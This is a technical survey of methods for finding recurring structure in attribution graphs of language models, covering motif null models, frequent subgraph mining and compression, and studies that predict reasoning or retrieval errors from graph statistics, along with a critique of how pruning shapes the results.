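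A small change makes the rewiring procedure respect layers and positions. The program still picks two edges, U → V and X → Y, and exchanges their targets, but only if U and X share a layer and token position, and V and Y also share a layer and token position. Each new edge then runs between the same two places (layer and position) as an old one, so it points forward. The number of edges between any two places stays fixed, as do the nodes' degrees. Any excess of feedforward loops that survived this comparison would have to come from which particular features connect rather than where they sit in the model.

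A null model can be too strict to reveal real patterns. If a layer and position contain only one or two features, few exchanges are possible, so the random graphs will be nearly identical to the original. No pattern would then look unusual, even if some were overrepresented in the model being studied. A practical study would need several null models of increasing strictness and would report at which one a pattern's excess over the random graphs disappears.

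Testing weights and signs requires a different shuffle. The census counts an edge that barely survived pruning the same as the strongest edge in the graph. A researcher could leave all the edges in place and exchange their weights among edges that connect the same pair of layers, then check whether strong edges meet in feedforward loops more often than in the shuffled graphs. Keeping the signs attached to the weights would also test for *coherent* loops, which are closer to what Lindsey and colleagues described. Even if signs fall at random, about 61% of feedforward loops will be coherent when 80% of edges are positive. Every shuffled graph has the same number of loops, so acyclicity can't inflate the result.

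Without weights or signs, three-node patterns have little more to give. Wegner's argument for chains applies equally to forks and fan-ins: in an acyclic graph with fixed degrees, each extra feedforward loop means one fewer of each. The total numbers of edges and of sets of three nodes are also fixed, and this determines the two remaining patterns. If rewiring adds *k* feedforward loops, the six counts change as follows:

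| Pattern | Change |
|---|---|
| Feedforward loop | +*k* |
| Chain | −*k* |
| Fork | −*k* |
| Fan-in | −*k* |
| One edge | +3*k* |
| No edges | −*k* |

All six Z-scores therefore have the same size, and only their signs differ. After normalisation, every entry in the significance profile is about 0.41 or −0.41. An attribution graph would have one of two profiles with opposite signs, depending on whether it had more or fewer feedforward loops than expected. The profile could distinguish arithmetic from poetry, or one model from another, only if one had more loops than expected and the other had fewer. A comparison between tasks would have to use the size of the excess, with some correction for graph size.

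There are more possible patterns with four nodes than with three. Milo and colleagues list 199 that connect all four nodes, and 24 of these contain no cycles. Counting four-node patterns takes much longer because a graph of 433 nodes has about 13 million sets of three nodes but 1.4 billion sets of four, and the usual method repeats the count on every random graph.

Bloem and de Rooij avoid that repetition by using motifs to compress the graph. Their program stores a pattern once, replaces each copy it finds with a single marked node, and records what is needed to restore the original. If this description is much shorter than the best one available under the null model, the pattern counts as a motif. The method needs no random graphs and doesn't have to find every copy, so it can handle networks with billions of edges. It still needs a null model, though, and the three that Bloem and de Rooij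 provide don't require edges to point forward. Feedforward loops in an attribution graph could therefore again count as motifs only because every edge in the graph points forward.

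## Finding frequent subgraphs whose nodes carry labels

A three-node census ignores labels, so it counts "Dallas" → "Texas" → "say Austin" as the same pattern as any other three-node chain. *Frequent subgraph mining* takes a collection of labelled graphs and returns every connected labelled pattern that appears in at least a chosen number of them, without needing the patterns specified in advance. Chemists use it to find fragments that many molecules share. In an attribution graph, features or supernodes would correspond to atoms and direct effects to bonds, provided that a label means the same thing in every graph.

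### Support

The *support* of a pattern *P* is the share of graphs that contain it:

support(*P*) = (number of graphs that contain *P*) / (number of graphs)

A graph contains a pattern if it has nodes with the same labels and edges between them in the same directions, whatever else the graph contains. A pattern that occurs fifty times in one graph still counts once for that graph.

A pattern never appears in more graphs than any of its parts, because every graph that contains the pattern also contains each part. If a small pattern falls below the frequency threshold, the search can therefore skip every larger pattern that contains it. This rule can fail when counting occurrences within a single graph. For example, if three "region" nodes all feed one "say the answer" node, the answer node occurs once, but the pattern of a "region" node feeding a "say the answer" node occurs three times.

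The rule doesn't work in reverse, since a subgraph can be rare even when each of its parts is frequent. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) finds a circuit for each of 1,000 prompts per task, then keeps the model components that appear in at least a chosen share of the circuits, along with the edges between those components. This amounts to applying a support threshold to single nodes. Two components that each appear in two thirds of the circuits might appear together in only one third, so the edge between them could be much less common than either component.

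### An example with three graphs

This example uses simplified graphs for the Dallas prompt, the Oakland prompt and an invented prompt, "The language spoken in the country containing Munich is", with the answer "German". We assume that each supernode is a single feature and that only the Dallas graph has the shortcut from city to answer.

A researcher labels the features "Dallas", "Oakland" and "Munich" as "city", and "Texas", "California" and "Germany" as "region". They label the three features that promote the final answer as "say the answer". The other features keep their own names.

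| Edge | Dallas | Oakland | Munich | Support with role labels | Support with feature indices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| city → region | Yes | Yes | Yes | 3/3 | 1/3 |
| region → say the answer | Yes | Yes | Yes | 3/3 | 1/3 |
| capital → say a capital | Yes | Yes | No | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| say a capital → say the answer | Yes | Yes | No | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| city → say the answer | Yes | No | No | 1/3 | 1/3 |
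| language → say a language | No | No | Yes | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| say a language → say the answer | No | No | Yes | 1/3 | 1/3 |

With role labels and a support threshold of two thirds, the first four edges meet the threshold. They form one pattern, in which the chains city → region and capital → say a capital both lead to "say the answer". The Dallas and Oakland graphs both contain this pattern, so its support is 2/3. The smaller chain city → region → say the answer has a support of 3/3. The feedforward loop formed by the shortcut falls below the threshold because it occurs only in the Dallas graph.

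With raw feature indices as labels, the four-edge pattern is no longer frequent. "Dallas" → "Texas" and "Oakland" → "California" are now different edges, each with a support of 1/3. Only "capital" → "say a capital" reaches the threshold, since the two prompts share a template, and that edge alone doesn't show the two-step reasoning.

Merging labels into coarser ones can raise a pattern's support but never lower it. If "capital" and "language" both became "requested attribute", and the features that promote them were merged in the same way, the four-edge pattern would have a support of 3/3. High support under very broad labels is therefore weak evidence that the graphs have much in common.

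### How gSpan searches

gSpan (Yan and Han, 2002) became the standard algorithm. It starts from frequent single edges and adds one edge at a time, checking only the graphs that contain the current pattern. If too few of them contain the extended pattern, it stops extending that pattern.

The main difficulty is that a program can build the same pattern in several ways. It can assemble the four-edge pattern above in eight orders, so a naive program would find and count it eight times. Comparing every new pattern with all the earlier ones would be slow, because checking whether two graphs are the same can take a long search.

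gSpan avoids this by giving each pattern a unique code. It walks through the pattern from one node, going as deep as it can before backtracking, and writes down each edge as a list of five items:

(*i*, *j*, label of *i*, label of the edge, label of *j*)

where *i* and *j* number the nodes in the order the walk reached them. The chain city → region → say the answer has four such codes. The walk can start at either end, or it can start in the middle and go either way first. gSpan ranks codes in a fixed order, much like words in a dictionary, and takes the lowest as the pattern's official code. Two patterns are identical exactly when their official codes match.

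New edges can attach only to nodes on the path from the walk's first node to its latest one, which prevents many duplicates. If the program still reaches a code that isn't the lowest for its pattern, it drops that code and everything that would grow from it, since the search will find the same patterns on another branch. The original version ignores edge direction, but a researcher can record direction in the edge label.

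On a standard set of 340 chemical compounds, Yan and Han's program took 10 seconds to find all patterns with a support of at least 6.5%, whereas an earlier algorithm had taken 10 minutes.

### Choosing patterns that compress the graphs

A pattern can have high support just because its parts are common. Suppose two edges that share a node each appear in 90 of 100 graphs, independently of each other. They will appear together in about 81 graphs, which is above a two-thirds threshold. Another two edges might appear in only 30 graphs each, but always together. This is much better evidence of a shared structure, but a search with the same threshold would miss it.

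The *minimum description length* principle deals with this by favouring the patterns that allow the shortest complete description of the data. Galbrun (2022), in *The Minimum Description Length Principle for Pattern Mining*, gives the quantity to minimise as

*L*(*M*) + *L*(*D* | *M*)

where *L*(*M*) is the number of bits needed to write down a set of patterns *M*, and *L*(*D* | *M*) is the number needed to describe the data *D* with their help. Patterns that the description uses often get short codewords. A pattern that accounts for a share *u* of all codewords used costs −log<sub>2</sub>(*u*) bits each time, so one with a quarter of the uses costs 2 bits.

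In the example, recording which of the 100 graphs contain an edge takes about 47 bits if 90 of them do, and about 88 bits if 30 do. The two common edges therefore take 94 bits, and treating them as one pattern saves nothing because the presence of one gives no information about the other. The two rarer edges take 176 bits separately but 88 together, which saves 88 bits minus the bits needed to write down the pattern once.

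The saving can also be used to test whether a pattern is due to chance. Bloem and de Rooij explain that if a null model produced the data, the probability that any other code beats the null model's own code by *k* bits or more is at most 2<sup>−*k*</sup>. A saving of 10 bits or more would therefore occur by chance less than once in a thousand times. The description has to include the pattern itself, so trying many candidates doesn't make the test too lenient. But the test is less informative when the null model is unrealistic.

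Compression also reduces repetition in the results. Once one pattern describes a group of edges, adding a slightly different version of it barely improves the compression, so the selected set tends to exclude such near-duplicates.

Compression has two weaknesses. Someone has to choose how to design the code, and Galbrun notes that this freedom can lead to accusations of "putting your fingers on the scale". Compression also doesn't distinguish subgraphs that reflect a mechanism from those that reflect repeated wording in the prompts. If every prompt contains "the capital of the state containing", the features for those words will appear together in nearly every graph and compress very well.

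Bloem (2021), in *Finding Motifs in Knowledge Graphs using Compression*, extends the method to graphs with labels. Bloem's patterns can mix fixed labels with variables, which match any node. This might remove some of the need for role labels. In the three-graph example, the pattern

capital → say a capital → *x* ← *y* ← *z*

matches both the Dallas and the Oakland graph even with raw feature indices, since *x*, *y* and *z* can stand for different features in each. In a real attribution graph, however, the answer node would have many incoming paths, so the variables would match in many ways and the pattern would say little. The method partly accounts for this, because it has to spend bits on recording which node fills each variable. Bloem's program found no motifs in random graphs and recovered motifs planted in them, which would be a sensible first check for attribution graphs too.

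### Dense graphs and uncertain edges

Yan and Han's chemical compounds averaged 27 nodes and 28 edges, so most of the patterns in them looked like trees. The attribution graph for "How do I make a bomb?" had 69 nodes and 876 edges. Denser graphs can contain many more connected patterns. If enough graphs share a chain of 20 edges between differently labelled nodes, the chain contains 210 connected patterns with at least one edge. If they instead share an answer node with 20 differently labelled inputs, every non-empty subset of those inputs forms a pattern with the answer node, giving more than a million patterns.

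Grouping features into supernodes makes the graphs much easier to mine. On 15 graphs, the pipeline of Patel and colleagues produced an average of 7.1 groups when GPT-5 mini was given only the 50 most influential features, and 8.3 when it was given all of them. Graphs with eight nodes are small for gSpan. But the pipeline doesn't produce edges between the groups. The obvious way to get them is to add up the direct effects of one group's features on another's. With dozens of features per group, this would connect almost every pair of groups, so the researcher would have to discard the weak edges.

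gSpan treats edge labels as categories, so it can't use weights directly. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026), which applies attribution graphs to models that also process images, removes edges whose absolute weight is below a small threshold. A rule like this keeps strong negative edges along with strong positive ones. Unless the label also records the sign, the search will match a graph where "Texas" promotes "Austin" with one where it suppresses it. Adding up effects creates a further problem, because effects of +5 and −4 between two groups leave only +1, which looks like a weak connection.

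Sorting edges into "strong positive", "weak positive" and "negative" would keep more information but make matches easier to miss. Suppose each edge in a pattern independently has a 90% chance of falling in its usual category. A four-edge pattern would then match in about 66% of graphs, just below a two-thirds threshold, even if the model used the same mechanism every time. A ten-edge pattern would match in about 35%. Exact matching therefore favours small patterns, and errors in node labels would increase this bias.

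### One motif in different layers

If labels include the layer, a "region" feature in layer 8 won't match one in layer 10. Leaving out the layer fixes this, but graphs can still fail to match because they differ in the number of steps. One graph may have a direct edge from "region" to "say the answer", while another has an extra feature in between. A researcher could merge neighbouring nodes with the same role, or draw an edge wherever one node influences another along any path, though the second option makes the graphs even denser.

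Merging features from different layers into supernodes can also create cycles, which the original attribution graphs can't contain. For example, if the "region" group has features in layers 5 and 12 and the "capital" group has one in layer 8, edges can run in both directions between them. gSpan can handle cycles, but they make it harder to interpret a pattern as a sequence of steps.

Chip designers have a similar problem because different arrangements of logic gates can compute the same function. *CellE* (Ren, Wang and colleagues, 2026) first applies rewriting rules, such as replacing NOT(AND(*a*, *b*)) with NAND(*a*, *b*), to group equivalent arrangements. It then mines the result with a version of gSpan adapted to directed graphs. Chip components built from the patterns it finds reduce circuit area by 15% on average. Boolean algebra guarantees that the grouped arrangements are equivalent,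 but nobody has comparable rules for features, so a researcher would have to establish equivalence by experiment.

### Clustering the patterns themselves

A successful search still returns many versions of the same finding. The three small graphs above yield ten frequent patterns with at least one edge, all subgraphs of the four-edge pattern. One way to reduce this redundancy is to keep a pattern only if no larger pattern containing it has the same support. This leaves the city → region → say the answer chain, with a support of 3/3, and the full four-edge pattern, with a support of 2/3.

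This helps less when near-duplicates differ by a graph or two. de Graaf, Kok and Kosters (2007), in *Clustering with Lattices in the Analysis of Graph Patterns*, group patterns that occur in nearly the same graphs. Their distance between patterns *P* and *Q* is

*d*(*P*, *Q*) = (*s*<sub>*P*</sub> + *s*<sub>*Q*</sub> − 2*s*<sub>*PQ*</sub>) / (*s*<sub>*P*</sub> + *s*<sub>*Q*</sub> − *s*<sub>*PQ*</sub>)

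where *s*<sub>*P*</sub> and *s*<sub>*Q*</sub> are the numbers of graphs containing each pattern and *s*<sub>*PQ*</sub> is the number containing both. This is the Jaccard distance between the two sets of graphs. In the example, the full pattern occurs in two graphs and the chain in three, so the distance between them is 1/3. De Graaf and colleagues applied the method to the 1,229 most frequent fragments in a set of 4,069 molecules. They first merged patterns only if one contained the other, which is a useful restriction. Without it, two unrelated mechanisms that the same prompt template always triggers would have a distance of zero.

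### The state of labelled mining on attribution graphs

As of early December 2026, no published study appears to have run frequent subgraph mining on attribution graphs built with transcoders and labelled nodes.

The closest published work may be an appendix to *StructLens* by Sakajo, Hudi and colleagues (2026). For each layer of a model, they build a tree that links every token to the earlier token whose residual-stream vector is closest to its own. They then search the trees from one multiple-choice question for subtrees of eight nodes that appear in at least two layers. In Llama 3.1 8B, one such subtree links the words "The following are multiple choice questions about college" in order and appears in 12 layers. This is labelled subgraph mining inside a language model, but the nodes are tokens rather than features, the edges show similarity rather than influence, and the patterns recur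 across layers of one input rather than across prompts. *From Token Lists to Graph Motifs* reports "motif families" such as code-like templates and punctuation-heavy patterns, but these are groups of single features with similar surrounding text.

Most of what a first run needs already exists. Patel and colleagues have released the data for their 100 capitals graphs, whose supernodes could serve as nodes. The supernodes would need renaming first, because GPT-5 mini was instructed to choose the most specific name the evidence supports, preferring "say California" to "say a place". Specific names make a single graph easier to read, but they would split the two-step pattern across dozens of labels, much as raw indices do. A second pass could map the names to roles such as "region", or a researcher could start from the four roles in *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting*.

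After adding edges between the groups, the researcher could use an existing gSpan program, such as the one in SPMF's *Mining Frequent Subgraphs using the gSpan Algorithm*. Its output lists the graphs that contain each pattern, which de Graaf and colleagues' clustering requires. For compression, *Directed Graph Grammars for Sequence-based Learning* (2025) describes a procedure that already works on collections of directed graphs. It repeatedly finds common subgraphs and replaces each with a single node until every graph is a single node.

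The capitals graphs would make a good trial because the expected result is known. Patel and colleagues' pipeline missed the intermediate place in three of them, so no pattern that includes a correct "region" node could have support above 97%. Much lower support for the pattern city → region → say the answer would suggest that the edges or labels were too unreliable for mining. Adding other two-step questions, such as Birardi's questions about authors and company founders, would show which patterns depend on the capitals template.

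Patel and colleagues' 1,000 Wikipedia graphs would be a harder test. The sentences cover many subjects and share no template, so even a real mechanism might appear in only a few percent of the graphs. To find it, the researcher would have to lower the threshold, and the number of accidental patterns would rise quickly.

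## What graph structure reveals about right and wrong answers

Researchers can also compare attribution graphs by reducing each one to a list of statistics, such as density or path lengths, and training a classifier to predict from them whether the model's output was correct. This doesn't require matching nodes or searching for particular patterns. Because the labels come from outside the graph, the method directly tests whether a graph's shape carries information about the computation. Two groups have done this on large labelled collections, one of mathematical reasoning steps and the other of questions about retrieved documents.

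### Errors in reasoning steps

Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, studied Llama 3.1 8B Instruct as it solved problems step by step. The problems were Boolean expressions (combinations of True and False), arithmetic expressions with up to ten operators, and GSM8K, a standard set of school-level word problems. They trained a per-layer transcoder for every MLP layer and made one graph for each step, at its last token.

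For the Boolean and arithmetic problems, they kept a step only if a larger language model and an automatic check of the values agreed on its label. For GSM8K they relied on the language model. They also discarded everything after the first wrong step, because it is unclear whether a correct calculation from a wrong number should count as correct. This left 126,624 Boolean steps, 155,434 arithmetic steps and 8,737 GSM8K steps, of which 0.2%, 1.2% and 6.6% were wrong.

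Zhao and colleagues pruned each graph to the nodes and edges that account for 80% of the influence on the output. They then computed three groups of statistics:

- *Global statistics*: the number of active features, the number of nodes left after pruning, the probability of the most likely next token, and the entropy (spread) of the model's predictions.
- *Node statistics*: the size of the features' activations, the influence of the nodes (with separate figures for error nodes), and the number of features in each layer.
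- *Topological statistics*: the number, density and weights of the edges, along with measures of path length, connectedness and how central the busiest nodes are.

A gradient boosting classifier, which combines many small decision trees, used these features to predict whether a step was wrong. The scores below are AUROCs, the percentage chance that the classifier gives a randomly chosen wrong step a higher error score than a randomly chosen correct one. Random guessing would score 50.

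| Classifier trained on | Boolean | Arithmetic | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same kind of problem | 75.9 | 92.5 | 70.2 |
| Boolean | – | 69.6 | 44.4 |
| Arithmetic | 61.6 | – | 57.0 |
| GSM8K | 45.8 | 55.1 | – |
| All three | 65.2 | 90.5 | 70.6 |
| Best baseline | 58.8 | 76.5 | 62.6 |

Arithmetic errors are so rare that the classifier would raise many false alarms despite its impressive score. Among 10,000 arithmetic steps, about 120 would be wrong. To catch 114 of them, the classifier would also have to flag about 3,700 correct steps. Although the Boolean dataset is large, its test set contains only about 50 wrong steps, which makes the Boolean score less certain.

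The best baselines were scores computed from the model's output logits. Zhao and colleagues also trained probes on the model's residual-stream vectors, averaged over each step, but the probes barely beat guessing. This is surprising because the transcoder features are computed from the residual stream. On arithmetic, plain logistic regression scored 89.5 with the graph statistics and 54.2 with the averaged vectors. Averaging may remove the useful information, or about 1,500 wrong examples may be too few to train a probe with 4,096 inputs. A better probe might narrow the gap considerably.

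The classifiers transferred poorly between domains. Two of the six transfers did worse than guessing, and on arithmetic the best baseline, which needs no training, beat both classifiers trained on other problems. Zhao and colleagues conclude that errors have different structural signatures in different domains. The classifiers may instead have learned which kinds of step tend to go wrong in each dataset, which would also transfer poorly.

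*CodeCircuit* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) applied the same method to lines of code written by Gemma-2-2B. The method scored 79.9 on Python, 72.2 on C++ and 68.1 on Java, but only 53 to 62 when trained on one language and tested on another, even though the programming tasks were equivalent. So far there is little evidence of a general graph shape that distinguishes wrong reasoning from right.

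*Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (Shen, Tan and colleagues, 2026) tested Zhao's method on the related problem of detecting written reasoning that doesn't reflect how the model reached its answer. The method was right 68% of the time on questions about common misconceptions, compared with 61% for a language model acting as judge. On algebra questions, the method was right 63% of the time and the judge 74%. On two other datasets, the method ran out of memory.

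### How much of the signal is shape

Zhao and colleagues removed each group of statistics in turn and retrained the arithmetic classifier. The AUROC fell from 92.5 to 90.9 without the topological statistics, to 89.6 without the global statistics, and to 88.3 without the node statistics.

Topology therefore adds 1.6 points to what the other groups provide, out of 42.5 points above chance. That gain may not come from the pattern of connections, because the topological group also includes the number of edges and their weights. The node statistics add the most, at 4.2 points, but the study doesn't separate activation size from how activations are distributed over layers.

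The global group, which adds 2.9 points, includes two measures of confidence, the top token's probability and the entropy. On their own these scored only 62 and 60, so confidence at the end of the step is not the main source of the arithmetic result. Removing any one of the three groups lowers the score only slightly because the groups overlap heavily. Nobody has reported how well the topological statistics do alone, so they may contain much information that the other groups duplicate.

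In another check, Zhao and colleagues made the graph at the last token of the previous step, before the model had written any of the step being classified. The AUROC was still 86.0 on arithmetic and 68.7 on Boolean problems. On GSM8K it was 70.3, as good as with the graph made afterwards. Because this graph is made before the step, the classifier can't be detecting a trace of the faulty calculation. It could be detecting the model's preparation for the step, or simply how hard the step is. For example, multiplying −9 by 54 is more likely to go wrong than restating the expression, and the text so far may already indicate which comes next.

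Some of the statistics also measure the length of the text. The transcoders keep at most 128 active features per layer at each token, or 4,096 across all 32 layers, so the total number of active features will grow almost in proportion to the number of tokens. Zhao and colleagues present this total as one of five "topological fingerprints" of error on GSM8K, but it may be little more than a token count.

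### Answers based on retrieved documents

In *Why Retrieval-Augmented Generation Fails*, Guo, Lin and colleagues (2026) looked at whole answers instead of single steps. In retrieval-augmented generation, a search system finds relevant passages and adds them to the prompt. The model can still answer wrongly even when the passages contain the right information. Guo and colleagues ran Llama-3 8B Instruct on HotpotQA, 2WikiMultihopQA and MuSiQue, three sets of questions that require combining facts from several passages. Another language model graded the answers, and the researchers took 500 correct and 500 incorrect ones from each set.

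Their graphs are coarser than the ones discussed so far. They summed the effects between transcoder features by token, so an edge shows how much one token influenced another. They compared the graphs on six metrics. One is the highest *PageRank*, a score that is high for nodes receiving edges from other high-scoring nodes. Two are shares of *triads*, or sets of three nodes, as in the triad census. The last column below gives the expected effect of adding edges at random to a fairly sparse graph.

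| Metric | Correct answers, compared with incorrect | Effect of extra random edges |
|---|---|---|
| Longest directed path | Longer | Longer |
| Average edges per node | Higher | Higher |
| Density | Higher | Higher |
| Share of triads with no edges | Lower | Lower |
| Share of "branching" triads | Higher | Higher |
| Highest PageRank | Lower | No fixed effect |

Guo and colleagues conclude that correct answers come from deeper, better connected and less concentrated processing. They report similar contrasts for Qwen-3 8B. In Llama, correct answers also had a larger share of their active features in the middle layers (roughly 8 to 18), while incorrect answers had a larger share in the early layers.

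The meaning of "branching" is unclear. The paper defines a branching triad as two nodes that both point to a third (a fan-in), which would mean that information from two tokens merges. But it discusses the result as evidence that one node passes information to several others (a fork). The interpretation depends on which pattern the program counted.

Either way, the triad results may follow from density. Suppose a share *q* of all pairs of nodes are connected, with edges placed at random in the forward direction. The expected shares of triads are

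no edges: (1 − *q*)³

fan-in: *q*²(1 − *q*)

and the share of forks is the same as that of fan-ins. If *q* rises from 0.10 to 0.15, the share with no edges falls from 73% to 61%, and the share of fan-ins roughly doubles, from 0.9% to 1.9%. Guo and colleagues didn't compare their triad counts with random graphs, so five of their six findings could be one finding: graphs of correct answers have more edges for their size. The paper shows the metrics only as radar charts, without the values one would need to check this.

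Path length is also hard to interpret. The formal definition has one node for each token at each layer, but the construction sums effects by token position. If each token is a single node, a long path passes through many tokens, not many layers, and a longer text allows longer paths. In one example in the appendix, the model stops a step early and names an actor when the question asks for the character he played. In another, it answers "Not mentioned". Errors like these can come with short written reasoning, which could by itself make their graphs shallow.

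*Transcoders Trace Visual Grounding and Hallucinations in Vision-Language Models* (Damianos, Voukoutis et al., 2026) found no such difference in depth. Across 50 correct and 100 hallucinated answers that Gemma 3-4B gave about images, the average path had 3.14 nodes for correct answers and 3.13 for hallucinated ones. Hallucinations did rely slightly more on a few dominant features, which loosely agrees with Guo's finding about concentration. A classifier using five structural statistics reached an AUROC of 68. It relied most on the distance between the tokens at the two ends of a path, which could also depend on the length of the text.

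Guo and colleagues also trained a neural network on their graphs, using 500 graphs from each question set for training and validation and 500 for testing. Its accuracy was on average 11.53% higher than that of the only baseline, which was asking the model whether its own answer was correct. The paper doesn't say whether this means percentage points, and elsewhere it describes a rise from 56.5% to 61.6% as a 9% improvement. The network receives the type of each node, such as question, context or answer, and its final step sums the node representations over the whole graph. It can therefore learn how long the question, passages and answer are, and may not need the edges.

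### Length, position and confidence

Response length deserves a separate baseline because it often predicts errors well. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) found that length alone often matched or beat more elaborate methods of detecting hallucinations. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) reports that length predicted correctness on the competition problems in MATH-500 with an AUROC of 84 to 93 across eight models. For models that interpret chest X-rays, *HalluCXR* (2026) reports an AUROC of 84.3 from length alone and 85.8 after adding confidence and two other variables.

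These figures concern whole answers, so they don't show that length explains Zhao's results for single steps. In *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026), length didn't explain the performance of every detector tested, even though the share of hallucinated responses from one model rose from 27% in the shortest fifth to 85% in the longest. If Guo's incorrect answers were also longer than the correct ones, length would tend to make their paths longer, which is the opposite of what Guo and colleagues found. Without the lengths of those answers, we can't tell whether this effect counts for or against their interpretation.

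The three larger studies controlled for the main rival explanations to different degrees:

| Rival explanation | Zhao and colleagues | Guo and colleagues | He and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | Largely, on arithmetic | One baseline, the model's verdict on itself | Separate baselines, all below 60 |
| Length of the text | Partly, by number of operators | No | No |
| Position in the solution | No | Does not apply | No |
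| Graph size | No, size is among the inputs | No | No, size is among the inputs |

Zhao and colleagues report separate arithmetic results for expressions with five, seven and ten operators, and their method beat the baselines at each level, so the length of the original problem can't explain the whole advantage. But a step's position within a problem could still help the classifier, because later steps have more text before them and a wrong step is always the last one kept.

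Line position is a more serious problem in *CodeCircuit*. A language model labelled each line of code and was told to mark every line after the first violation of the task's requirements as wrong. Later lines are therefore wrong more often, regardless of what the code-writing model computes while producing them. *CodeCircuit* reports that its AUROC on Python rises from about 80 to nearly 92 as programs grow from 10 to 30 lines, and attributes the rise to richer internal activity. A classifier that had only learned to estimate the line number might improve in the same way.

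Training a second classifier on length, position and confidence would show how much the graph statistics add. *Structural Graph Probing of Vision-Language Models* (2026) makes a similar comparison using graphs of correlated neurons. Its graph-based classifiers detected hallucinations better than classifiers given only the average word vectors of the question and answer.

A stricter test would sample the next step many times from the same unfinished solution, so that some continuations were right and others wrong. The problem, the earlier text and the position would then be the same for every sample. The graph made before the step would also be identical, so it couldn't help the classifier. Only differences that arise while the model writes the step would remain, though the researcher would still have to match the steps on length.

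### Predicting an error without explaining it

Even a statistic that passed such a test might not describe a mechanism. Suppose hard multiplications activate many weak features for competing digits. Those features would add nodes and edges to the graph, and the model would also make more mistakes on these steps. Graph density would then predict errors even though no particular pattern of edges caused them. Many different subgraphs can also have the same density, so a density value doesn't identify a motif to investigate.

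Both groups tried to correct errors as well as predict them. Zhao and colleagues describe two cases. Given (7\*((5+9)+7)), the model correctly computed 5 + 9 = 14 but then multiplied 14 by 7 instead of first adding 7. The classifier flagged the step, and the researchers traced the error to a highly active feature in the last layer that was associated with multiplication. When they set this feature to zero, the model added 14 and 7 and reached the correct answer, 147. In the other case, the model answered −42 for (−(5+(4\*9))). When the researchers amplified a multiplication feature, it gave the correct answer, −41.

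These cases are good evidence that the chosen features can change the answer, but much weaker evidence about structure, because the classifier has no information about what any feature represents. The researchers themselves recognised that the features were about multiplication. Suppressing a multiplication feature may also make the model less likely to write "Multiply" regardless of what caused the mistake. Zhao and colleagues call the intervention a proof of concept and report neither a success rate over many errors nor a comparison with random features.

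Guo and colleagues studied MuSiQue questions with passages that mixed useful and distracting information. They found that the question's tokens influenced one another more strongly when the model answered correctly. When it answered wrongly, the question had a stronger direct influence on the parts of the answer that matched the retrieved text. They therefore tested an intervention on 667 such questions. In the early layers, they multiplied attention among the question's tokens by 1.5 and halved attention to the retrieved passages. In later layers, they multiplied attention between the question and the generated text by 1.5.

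Accuracy rose from 56.5% to 61.6%, or about 34 more correct answers. The improvement is useful if it holds up, but Guo and colleagues don't report trying other ways of reweighting attention, so it may not depend on their diagnosis. The intervention also doesn't target any of the six metrics. Connecting the gain to those metrics would require showing that the graphs became deeper or less concentrated on the questions where the answer improved.

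Work on simpler classifiers shows that predicting a model's errors doesn't guarantee being able to correct them. *Detection Without Correction* (2026) reports that probes could detect hallucinations from a model's activations, but steering the activations failed to correct them. Graph statistics give even less guidance on how to intervene, because a probe at least gives a direction in which to change the activations, while a high density or a long path doesn't indicate which features or edges to change.

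## How pruning shapes the patterns that are found

Most of the motif counts and graph statistics discussed so far come from pruned graphs. Pruning removes most of the nodes and nearly all the edges before a program counts feedforward loops or measures density. A pattern may therefore be common because the model uses it often or because pruning tends to leave it in place.

### How the algorithm ranks nodes and edges

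Ameisen and colleagues first take the absolute value of every edge weight and divide it by the total entering the same target, so that the edges into each node sum to 1. If *A*<sub>*ji*</sub> is the share of node *j*'s input that comes directly from node *i*, then *A*² holds the shares along paths of two edges, *A*³ along paths of three, and so on. Adding up all paths gives

*B* = *A* + *A*² + *A*³ + … = (*I* − *A*)<sup>−1</sup> − *I*

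where *I* is the identity matrix. The sum is finite because the graph has no cycles. The influence of node *i* on the output is then

influence(*i*) = Σ<sub>*j*</sub> *p*<sub>*j*</sub>*B*<sub>*ji*</sub>

where *j* runs over the output nodes and *p*<sub>*j*</sub> is the probability the model gives to that token.

This score can be pictured as a random walk that starts at the output and moves backwards. At each node, the walk follows an incoming edge with probability proportional to the edge's absolute weight. A node's influence is the probability that the walk passes through it. An edge's score is the probability that the walk crosses it, which is *A*<sub>*ji*</sub> times the influence of the edge's target (or times *p*<sub>*j*</sub> if the target is an output node).

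The algorithm ranks the nodes and keeps the top ones until they account for 80% of the total influence. It then recalculates the shares among the remaining nodes and keeps the top edges until they account for 98% of the total edge score.

Two details of the pruning algorithm affect what a later search can find. The algorithm ignores signs, so a feature with inputs of +10 and −9 appears to have two major influences, although they nearly cancel out. It also recalculates each input's share after removing nodes, so weak edges can count as strong. If the first step removes the sources of 70% of a feature's input, the second step treats the remaining 30% as all of it.

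The ranking is a fairly good guide to which features matter. Ameisen and colleagues ablated every feature on 20 prompts and found that influence predicted the effect on the output better than a feature's activation or its direct edge to the output. The influence of one feature on another had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect of ablation.

The cutoffs are less well justified. Ameisen and colleagues write that their "choice of thresholds is arbitrary". They set the values by hand to keep the important paths while making the graph small enough to read. Others have adopted the same values. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) uses 80% and 98% for Alibaba's Qwen-3 models. It also limits the graph to the 7,500 most influential features before pruning, so even its "full" graphs have already been filtered.

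*DifFRACT* (2026) applies the 80% and 98% defaults to a model that generates images. The pruned graphs had a median of 310 nodes for features in the model's image stream and 493 for features in its text stream, although the text graphs were smaller before pruning. The same percentages can produce graphs of quite different sizes, which affects any count that grows with graph size.

### Why converging paths survive

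A feature with no path to the output has zero influence, so pruning removes it however active it is. This changes the mix of patterns. Suppose "Dallas" activates "Texas" and also a feature for sports teams, and that "Dallas" and "Texas" both promote "Austin" while the sports feature has no effect on the answer. Of the four possible sets of three nodes, one is a feedforward loop, two are forks and one has a single edge. Pruning the sports feature leaves only the feedforward loop.

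If a graph has one output node and every feature left after pruning still has a path to it, any two branches that leave the same feature must meet again at or before the output. The simplest way for them to meet is a feedforward loop.

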